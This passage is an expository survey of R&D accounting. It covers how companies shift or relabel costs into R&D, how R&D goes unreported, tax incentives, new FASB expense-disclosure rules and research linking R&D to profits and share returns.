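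She also examined 190 company-years of large special items at leading US companies. Core earnings were unexpectedly high when companies reported restructuring costs or other charges that could easily hide ordinary costs. This was not the case for write-offs of buildings and losses on asset sales, which can't hide costs such as salaries. The difference makes it harder to attribute the result to troubled companies temporarily cutting their spending.

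McVay acknowledged a weakness in the model. Many special items are accruals, so a large write-off can lower the model's prediction and make normal core earnings look unexpectedly high. Fan, Barua and colleagues still found shifting when they repeated the test on quarterly data without current accruals in the model (*Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*, 2010).

The SEC still brings cases of this kind. In March 2023 it charged the technology company DXC with negligently misclassifying expenses as one-time costs related to mergers and restructuring, which raised its adjusted profit (Jones Day, *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*, 2023).

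#### Shifting costs into R&D

McVay suggested that managers probably also use R&D for classification shifting, but her test would usually miss it. Most US companies report R&D within selling, general and administrative expense or on a separate line next to it, so labeling an office cost as research does not change core earnings.

Managers have an incentive to report other costs as R&D because investors tend to value R&D more highly than other expenses. Shen (2013), in *Over-Reporting of R&D by Classification Shifting within Core Earnings*, tested for this practice at research-intensive US companies from 1975 to 2011 by estimating how much each company would normally spend on R&D and on other operating costs. When R&D was higher than expected, other costs tended to be lower than expected, which is consistent with managers moving costs between the two.

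A company with a fixed total budget would show the same pattern, because more research leaves less money for everything else. Shen offered three replies:

- A fixed budget should force other categories to trade off in the same way. Instead, cost of goods sold rose and fell with the remaining expenses, and so did selling and administrative costs other than R&D.
- The link was stronger when R&D was unexpectedly rising. Managers have a reason to move costs into R&D but less reason to move them out.
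- Unexpected R&D came with lower selling and administrative costs, which are easy to relabel as research, but not with a lower cost of goods sold.

The last reply is the least convincing, since a company that really does want to spend more on research would also find selling and administrative costs the easiest to cut. But the link was stronger when earnings fell short of forecasts, when managers approached retirement and in the fourth quarter, and a simple budget trade-off would not obviously produce those patterns.

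Shen also identified companies that looked like shifters and matched them with others of similar size, industry and profitability. Investors reacted to the two groups similarly at first, but over the next five years the suspected shifters had lower profitability and share returns. This fits the idea that some of what they reported as R&D was not research, although failed research would have the same result.

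Shen reports that Hollis Skaife, Laura Swenson and Daniel Wangerin found unusually high R&D at companies that narrowly missed analysts' forecasts. Managers can attribute a narrow miss to investment in the future, and a higher R&D figure supports that explanation.

This finding complicates Terry's comparison. If companies that narrowly miss a forecast inflate their reported R&D, those that narrowly reach it will appear to have cut theirs, even if they have not. But relabeling cannot easily account for the gap in patents, so real cuts probably explain at least part of his result.

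Companies may also move costs out of cost of sales and into R&D, which raises gross profit. *The Impact of R&D Classification Shifting in High-Technology Industries*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, found that this makes companies more likely to reach benchmarks for gross margin, which is gross profit as a share of sales. Shen found no such link with cost of goods sold, perhaps because her sample covered more industries. According to the thesis, companies that shifted costs went on to get less innovation from each reported dollar of R&D, because the shifted costs produced none.

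#### An enforcement case

The SEC found that L90, an online advertising company later renamed MaxWorldwide, had improperly recorded about $26 million of operating expenses as R&D in 2000 and 2001. Shen says this was about a fifth of total operating expenses and that the SEC concluded the company had no real R&D. A new auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, discovered the misclassification, according to Chief Marketer's *MaxWorldwide Delays Filing Quarterly Results*.

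The R&D entries were part of a larger case in which L90 also overstated revenue by $4.9 million, or 9.2%, over five quarters. It did this partly by swapping advertising with other companies and exchanging cash to make the swaps look like sales. The case shows that a company can report a large R&D expense with no research behind it. It doesn't show how often the SEC would pursue a misclassified R&D figure on its own.

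### Reporting no R&D at all

About half of the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange report no R&D figure, not even a zero, according to *Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty*. Without a figure, readers have to guess whether a company had any R&D, whereas a reported zero means it had none.

A company might leave out its R&D figure to hide its plans from competitors, or for innocent reasons. The amount may be too small to matter to investors, the company may be unable to separate research from general expenses, or it may be careless about a requirement that regulators rarely enforce.

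Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, used patents to find companies that were probably doing research without reporting it. Among companies that left R&D blank, 10.5% applied for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported zero. The companies that left R&D blank but received patents had filings similar to those of companies that reported R&D, excluding the top 5% to 10%.

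A company with a patent may have had no R&D costs worth reporting that year, because the work may have been cheap or done years earlier. Koh and Reeb therefore looked at companies that had to change auditors for reasons unrelated to their own research, as happened when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Companies with patents but no R&D figure became more likely to report R&D under the new auditor. At least some of them must have had costs to report all along, and whether they reported them depended partly on what the auditor would accept.

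Non-reporting is also common elsewhere. *Mismeasuring Innovation Around the World* covers 29 countries and finds that companies with patents but no reported R&D average 23.69 patents a year, compared with 25.73 for companies that report R&D. The first average overstates patenting among non-reporters as a whole, because it leaves out non-reporters without patents.

The patent test can miss innovators. About 32% of the Italian companies in the study sought US patents but no domestic ones, compared with 2% to 3% in Korea, Taiwan and China. A researcher who searched only Italian patents would conclude that many active companies had produced nothing. Companies that rely on trade secrets do not appear in any patent database.

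Missing R&D figures can distort research on innovation. Suppose five of ten companies report R&D of 10% of sales and the other five leave the figure blank. Two of those five also spend 10%, and three spend nothing. The true average is 7%, but treating every blank as zero gives 5%, and dropping the companies with blanks gives 10%.

A 2022 comparison of six ways to handle missing R&D figures found that adding an indicator for companies that don't report R&D does not reliably remove the bias. Dropping companies without patents was especially harmful because it produced relationships that did not exist. The comparison favored multiple imputation, which fills in each missing figure several times with plausible values based on similar companies, then combines the results. The final estimate therefore reflects uncertainty about the missing figures, but the method still assumes that companies that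 don't report R&D are like the similar companies that do.

Companies also leave questions blank or report inaccurate figures in government surveys. Bessen (2026), in *Non-reporting of R&D and Software*, asks how much this explains why large companies appear to spend much more on R&D and software relative to their size than small ones do.

### Relabeling ordinary spending for a tax benefit

Relabeling can involve the same bookkeeping as shifting costs into R&D, but managers do it to satisfy a tax rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US tax code favors R&D more than any other type of investment, which gives companies an incentive to label more of their spending as R&D.

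The incentive to relabel costs as research depends on how the tax benefit is designed. Suppose a US company using the 14% version of the research credit relabels $5 million of ordinary wages as research for one year. Its credit rises by $700,000, but the relabeled wages also raise the base for the next three years, which lowers later credits by $350,000 in total. The company gains $350,000 overall, or less if it chooses the reduced credit that lets it keep its full research deduction.

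China offered a much larger reward for crossing a threshold. From 2008, companies could pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25% if they met several conditions, including a minimum ratio of R&D to sales.

| Annual sales | Required R&D as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 million yuan | 6% |
| 50 million to 200 million yuan | 4% |
| More than 200 million yuan | 3% |

A hypothetical company with sales of 1 billion yuan, R&D of 25 million and taxable profit of 80 million would need another 5 million yuan of R&D to reach 3% of sales. If it relabels 5 million of office costs as R&D and meets the other conditions, its tax falls from 20 million yuan to 12 million and its profit after tax rises from 60 million to 68 million. If it instead spends another 5 million on real research, its profit after tax rises to 63.75 million, even if the research is worthless.

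In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to show that unusually few companies had R&D ratios just below each threshold and unusually many had ratios just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. If the thresholds had no effect, the number of companies should change smoothly as the R&D ratio rises. The researchers measured how many companies moved by comparing the actual distribution with an estimate of what it would have been without the tax cut.

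Bunching shows that companies changed their reported R&D, but not whether they did more research. Chinese companies at the time recorded R&D within administrative expenses, which made it easy to relabel other administrative costs as R&D. Chen and colleagues therefore examined non-R&D administrative expenses and found that these dropped at the thresholds, as expected if companies were relabeling costs.

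The tax rule explains why other administrative costs drop when R&D reaches 3% of sales for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. Companies that do more research might also need less administration, but that would not explain why the drops occur at these levels.

Chen and colleagues separated real research from relabeling with a model in which companies weigh the tax saving against the cost of research and the risk of relabeling. They estimate that relabeling accounts for 24.2% of reported R&D. The share depends on the model, but most reported research appears to be real. They also estimate that doubling a company's R&D would raise its productivity by 9%.

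The US credit has no comparable threshold, so researchers cannot look for bunching. They can instead test whether companies report more R&D than expected when they have more to gain from the credit. *Limits of tax regulation* (2019), by Laplante, Skaife, Swenson and Wangerin, examines this kind of strategic classification. But higher reported R&D may also mean that the credit is encouraging research, as intended.

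US tax returns show that companies respond to the R&D tax credit largely by increasing the kinds of spending that qualify for it. They may be choosing different research projects or describing the same projects differently. It is hard to tell which from shareholder accounts, because a company can relabel a cost on its tax return without changing the R&D expense it publishes.

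## Rules that split expenses into finer parts

Two recent FASB rules require companies to partly break down expense totals such as R&D. ASU 2023-07 requires them to report the main expenses of each segment, a part of the business whose results top management tracks separately. ASU 2024-03 requires a table that splits each major expense line, including R&D, into types of cost such as pay and depreciation.

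| Rule | Annual reports | Quarterly reports | First filings by a calendar-year company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU 2023-07 | Years beginning after December 15, 2023 | Years beginning after December 15, 2024 | Annual report for 2024, then the first quarter of 2025 |
| ASU 2024-03 | Years beginning after December 15, 2026 | Years beginning after December 15, 2027 | Annual report for 2027, then the first quarter of 2028 |

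The dates for the segment rule come from Deloitte's *On the Radar*. According to CFO Dive, the FASB clarified the second rule's dates because companies whose fiscal years do not end in December could have read the original wording as requiring the table in a quarterly report before an annual one. A company with a June year-end starts with its annual report for the year to June 2028. Companies may adopt the rule early.

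### Segment expenses and the management test

Companies already had to report each segment's profit, but investors complained that they learned little about its expenses, as KPMG's *Improvements to reportable segment disclosures* explains. Under ASU 2023-07, a company discloses a segment expense if management judges it significant and the company both includes it in reported segment profit and regularly provides the figure to its chief operating decision maker (usually the chief executive or an executive committee), according to the law firm Debevoise (2023).

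According to PwC, the first test also covers amounts that are easily computed from regular reports, so a company cannot avoid the rule by giving its chief executive percentages instead of dollars. If a monthly report shows segment revenue of $500 million and R&D at 12% of revenue, the company has in effect provided an R&D figure of $60 million. The FASB did not define "significant", but BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* adds that an expense is significant if leaving it out would change where investors put their money. The amount left after subtracting the listed expenses and segment profit from revenue is called "other segment items", and the company must describe what it contains.

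The rule is meant to show investors the business as its managers see it, so what a company discloses depends on the reports its managers receive. Suppose the segment with $60 million of R&D also spends $100 million on selling and administration, and the chief executive's report lists the two separately. If the company combines them in the report as $160 million of operating costs, and no other regular report gives the split, the R&D figure can disappear from the segment note even though the segment's research and profit have not changed.

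Such a change has drawbacks. The chief executive must run the segment with less information, or ask for it only occasionally. If a change in internal reports alters the company's significant expenses, it must also restate earlier periods to match, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures*. The restated note would no longer show past R&D, but readers could still find it in the old filing and ask why it was removed.

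A company that lists no significant expenses for a segment has to explain what its decision maker uses instead. For example, the decision maker might receive only budgets or forecasts for the segment, or rely on expenses for the whole company, according to the advisory firm Stout.

Companies with a single segment must follow the rule too. A small drug company often has one segment and a chief executive who tracks R&D spending by drug. If those figures pass the three tests, the company must publish them, although Topic 730 requires only a total.

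By December 2026, a calendar-year company had published segment expenses in two annual reports and six quarterly ones. That is a short record for judging whether companies were trimming their internal reports. Compliance with the older segment rules gives some reason for concern. According to KPMG, SEC staff have worried for several years that companies disclose too few segments and leave out required information.

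The FASB also considered basing the expense table on the information managers see internally, and found that this varies between companies. Some companies said their managers saw company-wide expenses in no meaningfully finer detail than the published accounts already gave. Few companies would have split cost of sales further under this approach. The FASB concluded that the tables might not be comparable between companies, and that changes in internal reports could make one company's figures hard to compare over time. It therefore chose fixed categories for ASU 2024-03.

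### A $1,000 million R&D line

The expense table has five required categories: purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets, and depletion of oil, gas and other natural resources. A company must split any expense line on its income statement that contains at least one of these. It reports the rest of the line as one amount and describes it in words.

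The table below applies the rule to a hypothetical technology company that reports $1,000 million of R&D on its income statement.

| What the company paid for | Cost ($m) | Category in the published table |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay, including share awards | 380 | Employee compensation |
| Depreciation of its own servers | 90 | Depreciation |
| Yearly charge on chips held under finance leases | 60 | Depreciation |
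| Amortization of purchased patents | 20 | Intangible asset amortization |
| Rented cloud capacity | 290 | Other R&D |
| Outside contractors | 80 | Other R&D |
| Operating leases on buildings shared with other departments | 50 | Other R&D |
| Data subscriptions, supplies and travel | 30 | Other R&D |
| **Total** | **1,000** | |

Investors would see four figures: $380 million of compensation, $150 million of depreciation, $20 million of amortization and $450 million of other R&D. A note might describe the other R&D as mainly cloud services and contractors, without giving an amount for either. Investors would then not know how much the company spent on cloud services, its largest computing cost.

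The compensation figure is the most useful addition. If the company also publishes its number of researchers, a reader can check whether research pay has jumped while that number stayed flat. This could expose some of the shifting of office salaries into R&D described earlier. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the company still decides whose pay belongs to research and may use estimates to fill in the table.

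Some companies wanted to include contractor costs in employee compensation, to show what they spend on their whole workforce. Investors preferred to keep the two apart, and the Board agreed. Companies may disclose contractor costs voluntarily, but only separately from employee compensation. If this company replaced employees paid $50 million with contractors at the same cost, its R&D compensation would fall to $330 million and the remainder would rise to $500 million, with no change in the amount of research.

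How a company obtains its computing also affects the table. If the company replaced its $290 million of cloud services with chips under finance leases, on the terms in the earlier leasing example, the chips would add about $244 million a year to depreciation, raising it from $150 million to $394 million. Other R&D would fall to $160 million and total R&D to $954 million. Over the life of the leases, the difference would appear as interest.

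Operating lease cost gets a separate row only if all of it falls within a single expense line that the company must split. A developer that uses the same leased data center for research and for customers' requests divides the cost between two lines, so it can leave each share in the remainder of its line.

The table also does not show what a capitalized cost was originally spent on. If a developer capitalized its engineers' pay as software, the later charge would appear only as amortization or depreciation.

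The table gives more detail on some other items. If a company buys unfinished research outside a business acquisition and expenses it at once, the amount gets its own row, so readers can distinguish a large purchase from growth in the company's own research. When a partner reimburses part of the research cost, the company must either show the reimbursement or reduce each category by its share, and explain which it has done. In the FASB's sample table, a company reports R&D of $57,235 after subtracting a partner's $8,297 reimbursement, so readers can calculate that the total research cost was $65,532.

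From 2027, the international standard IFRS 18 similarly requires companies that group costs by function to disclose natural costs, such as employee benefits, depreciation and amortization, in a single note. But it does not require this breakdown in interim reports, and the figures may include costs the company capitalized during the year.

### When the income statement is already grouped by nature

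ASU 2024-03 requires a company to split the expense lines it presents, but doesn't specify which lines to present. It works best for a company that groups costs by function, because the table then also breaks those costs down by nature. The hypothetical firm from the first section could present its $240 million of costs, including $100 million of R&D, by function or by nature.

| Layout of the income statement | Lines on its face ($m) | What the new table adds |
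|---|---|---|
| By function | Cost of sales 80, R&D 100, selling and administration 60 | Pay of $20 million, $60 million and $40 million within the three lines |
| By nature | Staff pay 120, rented computing 85, other purchases 35 | Nothing about pay or rented computing; any depreciation within other purchases |

The functional layout shows that the firm pays its researchers $60 million, and a reader can add up its three pay figures to get total pay of $120 million. The natural layout shows only the total. Its pay line needs no further split because it consists entirely of one required category, and its rented computing line needs none because it contains no required category.

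The firm must still disclose its $100 million R&D total under Topic 730. But the FASB does not require companies to include functional totals such as R&D in the new table, so the firm does not have to divide that $100 million between pay and computing.

An AI developer with a single line for compute and infrastructure would fall in between. If the line included depreciation of its own servers and charges on leased chips, the developer would have to separate those costs from its cloud bills. Readers would learn how the developer obtained its computing, but not how much of that computing went to research.

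A stricter rule already requires charities and other not-for-profit organizations to publish a full breakdown of each function's expenses by nature. The FASB considered the same requirement for businesses, but companies said it would cost too much. It would have shown spending on rented computing within R&D wherever a company reported an R&D line.

### Investors' reasons and companies' objections

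In the FASB's 2016 and 2021 consultations, investors ranked more detail about expenses near the top of their requests. They mainly wanted it to forecast profit, which is harder when functional lines combine different kinds of costs. Separating depreciation and amortization also shows how much of an expense line requires no cash payment in the current year. Investors expected natural categories to be easier to compare across companies, since companies in the same industry define functions differently.

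They had asked mainly about cost of sales and administrative costs. The rule also covers R&D because the Board defined the affected expense lines by their contents, after concluding that their names varied too much between industries.

The draft of ASU 2024-03 drew 80 comment letters. Companies objected that their systems could not trace natural costs through shared departments, transactions between subsidiaries, acquired businesses and several currencies. Some also said investors seldom asked for such detail. The Board responded by limiting the required categories, allowing reasonable estimates and letting companies describe the remainder in words. It also dropped a proposed category for manufacturing expense and did not require companies to restate earlier years' figures.

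The Board decided that the benefits of better information justified the costs of a new rule, though it put a dollar value on neither and acknowledged that it had no objective way to measure them. It approved the expense rule 7–0 in June 2024, according to CFO Dive. Lugo reports in *FASB Publishes New Segment Expense Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* that the segment rule passed 6–1, with the academic Christine Botosan dissenting.

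The Board's judgment seems reasonable for pay and depreciation, which companies already record for other purposes. The benefit is smaller for R&D at a company that rents most of its computing, because the rental cost, which investors would most like to forecast, stays in the remainder.

Companies also worry that disclosure will help competitors. When the FASB wrote its original segment rule in the 1990s, some companies asked for an exemption where disclosure would do competitive harm. The Board refused because it thought that an exemption would allow widespread noncompliance and that a large company's segment would reveal no more than a small company with one business already did. The second argument is weaker for a segment that discloses research costs by product, since a rival might infer which products are closest to launch.

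The expense table reveals less about a company's plans because it doesn't list projects. A competitor trying to recruit the company's researchers might still use it to estimate their pay. If the hypothetical company employed 1,000 researchers, its table would imply average pay of $380,000.

Public companies also complained that some of their competitors were private and would not have to publish the table. The Board exempted private companies because of the cost and because their investors generally need less detail, though some members were open to revisiting the decision. An AI developer that stays private could therefore see how much a listed rival spends on research pay without disclosing its own figure.

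### Calls for delay in 2025 and 2026

At a public FASB roundtable on the expense rule on May 27, 2026, Boeing's director of accounting policy, Melinda Henbest, asked for more time because it was taking a long time to find out what the company could extract from its transaction records (Bloomberg Tax's *Businesses Struggle With Corporate Expense Reporting Timeline* (2026)). Eight days later, FASB chair Richard Jones told a conference that the effective date had not been deferred (Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026)).

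The start date had not changed about five months before the rule was due to take effect. At that point, *New rules strip the cover off corporate spending* (Lugo, 2026) reported that many companies still lacked the data. Multinationals with different accounting systems in different countries had the most work to do.

In December 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked the SEC to recommend that the FASB withdraw or suspend a related rule, ASU 2023-09, which requires more detail about income taxes. The Chamber argued that the rule requires this detail whether or not it matters to investors, and that complying costs too much. Companies also object to the cost of the expense table, but the Chamber's request concerned only the tax rule.

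Less frequent reporting could reduce the number of expense tables companies publish without any amendment to ASU 2024-03. Cohn (2026), in *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*, reports that FASB chair Jones was planning for a likely option to report every six months. A company that switched from quarterly reporting would publish the table twice a year instead of four times.

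## What investors and analysts learn from reported R&D

To measure how heavily a company invests in research, analysts usually start by dividing its R&D expense by its sales. The hypothetical firm from the earlier examples has $100 million of R&D and $290 million of sales, so its ratio is 34%. In *The Stock Market Valuation of Research and Development Expenditures*, Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis (2001) calculated the combined ratio for all listed US companies that did R&D. The combined ratio rose from 1.7% in 1975 to 3.75% in 1995, when the industry ratios were 16.6% for software and computer services and 11.9% for drugs.

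The ratio of R&D to sales makes companies of different sizes comparable, but it changes with sales as well as with research. If a firm's revenue fell by a tenth and its research budget stayed the same, a ratio of 34% would rise to 38%. The ratio also covers a single year, although a product on sale today may depend on a decade of research. Many analysts therefore also estimate R&D capital, the remaining value of a company's past research.

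### Turning yearly expenses into R&D capital

The usual method assumes that research loses a fixed share of its value each year:

K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t−1) + R(t)

K(t) is R&D capital at the end of year t, R(t) is that year's R&D expense, and d is the assumed yearly depreciation rate. If a firm starts with no R&D capital and spends $100 million a year on R&D, and the analyst sets d at 15%, its R&D capital is $100 million after one year, $185 million after two and $257 million after three. It levels off at about $667 million ($100 million ÷ 0.15), where yearly depreciation equals yearly spending.

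R&D capital takes a long time to reach its steady level. After ten years it is only $535 million, so an analyst with ten years of accounts for a much older company will miss a fifth of its R&D capital unless she also estimates how much the company had when those accounts began.

An influential database from the National Bureau of Economic Research depreciates R&D capital at 15% a year. Chan and colleagues used a simpler rule that counts all of this year's R&D, 80% of last year's, 60% of the year before that, and so on down to 20%. With steady spending of $100 million a year, their rule gives R&D capital of $300 million, less than half the $667 million that the 15% rate gives, though they considered the rule close to that rate.

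The analyst then restates the accounts as if the company had capitalized its R&D, recording R&D capital as an asset and charging its yearly depreciation against profit. The table shows the restated results for the hypothetical firm in two cases, one where R&D has long been flat at $100 million and one where it has grown 20% a year to reach $100 million. In both cases, the firm's reported pre-tax profit is $50 million on $500 million of other assets, a return of 10%.

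| R&D spending | Assumed d | R&D capital at start of year ($m) | Adjusted profit ($m) | Adjusted return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 3.3% |
| Flat | 15% | 667 | 50 | 4.3% |
| Flat | 30% | 333 | 50 | 6.0% |
| Growing 20% a year | 10% | 333 | 117 | 14.0% |
| Growing 20% a year | 15% | 286 | 107 | 13.6% |
| Growing 20% a year | 30% | 200 | 90 | 12.9% |

As in the earlier capitalization example, the adjustment leaves profit unchanged when spending is flat but lowers the return, here by up to two-thirds, depending on d. When spending is growing fast, it roughly doubles profit, and the choice of d barely affects the return.

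Adjusted profit, which treats R&D as capital, equals reported profit plus the year's increase in R&D capital. With steady growth, the adjusted return on assets is therefore an average of the reported return, weighted by the firm's other assets, and the growth rate of R&D, weighted by its R&D capital. If R&D is growing at a higher rate than the reported return, expensing makes the company look less profitable than capitalizing would, and if R&D is growing at a lower rate, expensing makes it look more profitable. Khallaf, Salama and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Sectional Determinants of Analyst Coverage for R&D Firms*, use a similar comparison, devised by the accounting scholar Baruch Lev and others, to sort companies into conservative and aggressive reporters.

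Adjusting earnings for R&D can also make shares look much cheaper. Chan and colleagues found that in 1995, software companies traded at 51.8 times reported earnings but 23.4 times adjusted earnings. For drug companies, the multiple fell from 27.2 to 20.9. The adjustment assumed that R&D has a useful life of five years, which they acknowledged may be too long for software and too short for drugs.

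### R&D and later profits

An analyst has reason to treat past R&D as an asset only if it tends to raise later profits. The FASB doubted in 1974 that anyone had shown such a link. In 1996 Lev and Theodore Sougiannis estimated how much current and past R&D contributed to earnings in a range of industries. They used the results to set depreciation rates, then restated companies' accounts as if the companies had capitalized their R&D. The restated figures were more closely associated with share prices than the published ones, which suggests that investors already saw lasting value in R&D.

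An investment's benefits can be large on average but still uncertain. In *Capitalization versus Expensing*, Kothari, Laguerre and Leone (2000) compared how uncertain the benefits are from R&D and from capital spending, such as buildings and equipment. They measured how much earnings varied over the five years following each of about 55,000 company-years from 1972 to 1992, then related this variability to R&D, capital spending, advertising, company size and debt. They expressed earnings and spending as fractions of book value, the shareholders' equity on the balance sheet.

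The coefficient on R&D was 0.067, about three times the 0.021 on capital spending. Extra R&D equal to 10% of book value was associated with a standard deviation of earnings higher by 0.67% of book value, compared with 0.21% for the same amount of capital spending. The average standard deviation was 11.5% of book value, so a moderate difference in R&D explains only a small part of how much a company's earnings vary.

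Expensing could produce some of this result, because every change in a research budget affects profit immediately, while depreciation spreads the cost of a factory over years. Kothari and colleagues checked by adding future R&D and depreciation back to earnings. The gap widened, with R&D at 0.114 and capital spending at 0.022. It remained after they adjusted for industry and growth, but was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for the volatility of the company's shares. They thought this control removed part of the effect they wanted to measure, since share prices already reflect uncertainty about earnings. *The Association between the Uncertainty of Future Economic Benefits and Current R&D* reports that R&D makes earnings more volatile than capital spending does, but only in research-intensive industries.

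The uncertainty of R&D's payoff matters more to lenders than to shareholders. Shareholders gain from unexpected successes and can spread the risk over many companies. Lenders receive the same interest however well a project turns out and, if it fails, can recover little by selling what remains. Kothari and colleagues did not say whether companies should capitalize R&D, because the answer depends on how much weight standard setters give each group.

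Curtis, McVay and Toynbee (2020), in *The changing implications of research and development expenditures for future profitability*, found strong evidence that the link between R&D and profit has also weakened. The decline coincided with a large increase in R&D spending, and they attribute it partly to changes in the nature and risk of the research. The link could also weaken if companies relabel more of their ordinary costs as R&D. An analyst who uses depreciation rates from Lev and Sougiannis's older data may therefore overestimate how much a dollar of research adds to profit today.

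Goyal and Wahal (2023) found in *R&D, Expected Profitability, and Expected Returns* that a company's current R&D helps predict its operating profitability, measured in cash, up to three years ahead and sometimes up to ten.

### R&D and share returns

Research may raise a company's profits, but investors can earn unusually high returns from research-intensive companies only if share prices do not already reflect the expected benefit. Chan and colleagues tested this with US shares from 1975 to 1995. Each April they sorted companies that did R&D into five equal groups, first by R&D relative to sales and then by R&D relative to the market value of the company's shares. They tracked each group's returns for three years.

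| Average yearly return over three years | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Companies with no R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by R&D relative to sales | 18.2% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Sorted by R&D relative to market value | 15.1% | 26.2% | 19.5% |

As a group, the stocks of companies with R&D returned 19.65% a year, almost the same as those of companies without it. Investors therefore seem to have priced research about right on average, even though the accounts showed it only as an expense.

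The second sort, by R&D relative to market value, gives a different result because a company can rank high either by doing a lot of research or by having a low share price. Shares in the top fifth had returned only 9.9% a year over the previous five years, about half the average for companies with no R&D. Low-priced shares of small companies often recover, so Chan and colleagues compared each company with others of similar size and book value relative to market value. The top fifth still outperformed these companies by 6.1 percentage points a year.

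One possible explanation for why companies with high R&D relative to market value beat similar companies is that managers who keep paying for research after years of poor results are showing confidence in the company's future, and investors are slow to notice. But companies with high advertising relative to market value also beat similar companies, by 3.1 percentage points a year. Investors may therefore be undervaluing struggling companies that keep investing, whether in research or in something else.

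Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique studied changes in R&D instead of its level. *An Examination of Long-Term Abnormal Stock Returns and Operating Performance* (2004) covers 8,313 cases between 1951 and 2001 in which a company unexpectedly raised its R&D by a significant amount. In the following years, both the companies' share returns and their operating performance were unusually strong. The stronger operating performance suggests that the shares rose when the research produced better results than investors had expected.

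#### Companies with good track records

Two companies with the same R&D expense may differ greatly in how well they use it. Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2012), in *Misvaluing Innovation*, estimated each company's ability at research from its own history:

1. Take the company's past eight years of data.
2. Estimate how strongly its sales growth was related to its R&D, as a share of sales, one year earlier. Repeat this for R&D two, three, four and five years earlier.
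3. Average the five estimates.

They then took the 30% of companies with the highest R&D relative to sales and compared those with good track records to those with poor ones. From July 1980 to December 2009, shares in the companies with good records returned 0.78 percentage points a month more than a standard model of share returns predicted. Shares in those with poor records returned 0.15 points less, a shortfall statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups is more than 11% a year. The companies with good records also later obtained more patents and launched more new products than companies with poor records that spent as much.

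The measure seems to capture something about research, although eight years of data give a noisy estimate and sales may grow because of good marketing or a booming market. Of the companies in the top fifth for ability, 70% were still in it a year later, compared with 54% in a simulation with random data. When Cohen and colleagues replaced R&D with random numbers, the difference in returns almost disappeared.

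An investor might struggle to profit from the pattern. The group with high R&D and the best records contained only about ten companies in an average month. A reviewer for the CFA Institute (2013), summarizing an interview with Malloy, suggested that some of these shares may trade too rarely for the strategy to be practical. The reviewer also could not tell whether the shares had beaten the market or whether their returns had only compensated investors for taking more risk.

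### Mispricing or payment for risk

Investors may earn high returns on research-intensive shares because the market undervalues research, or because they demand extra return for holding risky companies. It is hard to tell which, because researchers identify unusually high returns by comparing them with a model of what investors should earn for the risk they take. If the model leaves out a kind of risk, a fair return for taking that risk will look like a mistake by the market.

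Chan and colleagues found little sign that risk explained their result. In months when the market returned less than safe government debt, it fell short by an average of 3.25 percentage points, while the shares with the highest R&D relative to market value fell short by 2.60 points. Those shares also earned more per unit of volatility than the market.

Companies that spend more on R&D tend to have more volatile share prices. Chan and colleagues' estimates imply that a company with R&D of 23% of sales has monthly volatility about 2.2 percentage points higher than a company of the same size, age and industry with no R&D. Average monthly volatility for companies that do research is about 13%. Investors can avoid much of this risk by owning shares in many companies, so the risk need not bring a higher return.

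The result also depends on which model researchers use. *The Innovation Premium* reports that shares of the most research-intensive companies returned over 7% a year more than those of the least intensive, after adjusting for risk. But profitable companies have tended to earn higher returns whether or not they do research, and when Goyal and Wahal add cash profitability to their model, companies with high R&D earn no unexplained return. If they are right, an investor who forecasts profitability directly does not need to estimate R&D capital to predict returns. It remains unclear whether profitable companies earn more because they are riskier or because investors undervalue them.

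Cohen and colleagues offer evidence that a lack of information partly explains why track records predict returns. The relationship was weaker among companies that gave investors more guidance about future earnings. A difference in risk would not obviously produce this pattern, although companies that give guidance may differ in other ways.

Taken together, the studies do not support buying a company's stock just because it spends a large share of its sales on research. The case that investors misprice stocks is stronger for narrower groups, such as struggling companies that keep up their research and companies with good track records.

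### How analysts and companies add to the figure

Investors also rely on analysts to learn what the accounts omit. Barth, Kasznik and McNichols (2001), in *Analyst Coverage and Intangible Assets*, found that more analysts follow companies with high R&D for their industry, and that analysts put more effort into covering companies with more intangible assets. They argue that analysts have more to gain from covering companies whose accounts are less informative.

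Khallaf and colleagues revisited the link between R&D and analyst coverage using US data from 1985 to 2018 and concluded that company size fully explained it. Larger companies may get more out of their research, which would give analysts more reason to follow them. Among companies that do research, those with uncertain earnings or large distortions from expensing R&D had less coverage, so investors may get the least help from analysts where they need it most.

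Barron, Byard and colleagues (2002), in *High-Technology Intangibles and Analysts' Forecasts*, found that analysts' forecasts also agree less for high-technology manufacturers because those companies spend heavily on R&D. Disagreement can be a good sign if it means analysts are investigating independently, and Barron and colleagues conclude that analysts help investors form more accurate expectations of these companies' earnings.

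Companies may reveal more about their research when fewer analysts cover them. Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim (2023) studied companies that lost analyst coverage because brokerage firms merged or closed, which had nothing to do with the companies' own research. These companies soon began publishing more scientific papers than similar companies that kept their analysts, and the increase lasted.

#### What companies write about their research

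Companies also describe their research in words. Merkley (2011), in *More than Numbers*, counted the sentences about R&D in 20,990 annual reports that companies with R&D filed with the SEC from 1996 to 2007. The average report had about 31 such sentences, on subjects such as progress, competition and facilities.

Merkley found that companies wrote more about research when their earnings were weak. They may have been making excuses, but investors also need more explanation when a company's current profit is a poor guide to its future. The pattern was stronger at companies with more analysts and institutional shareholders, who can press managers for information. By contrast, companies were more likely to provide numerical earnings guidance when earnings were good.

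Investors seem to have learned something from the extra sentences. Share prices moved more when companies filed reports with more discussion of R&D. Afterward, the gap between traders' buying and selling prices was narrower, a sign that traders were less worried about trading with someone better informed.

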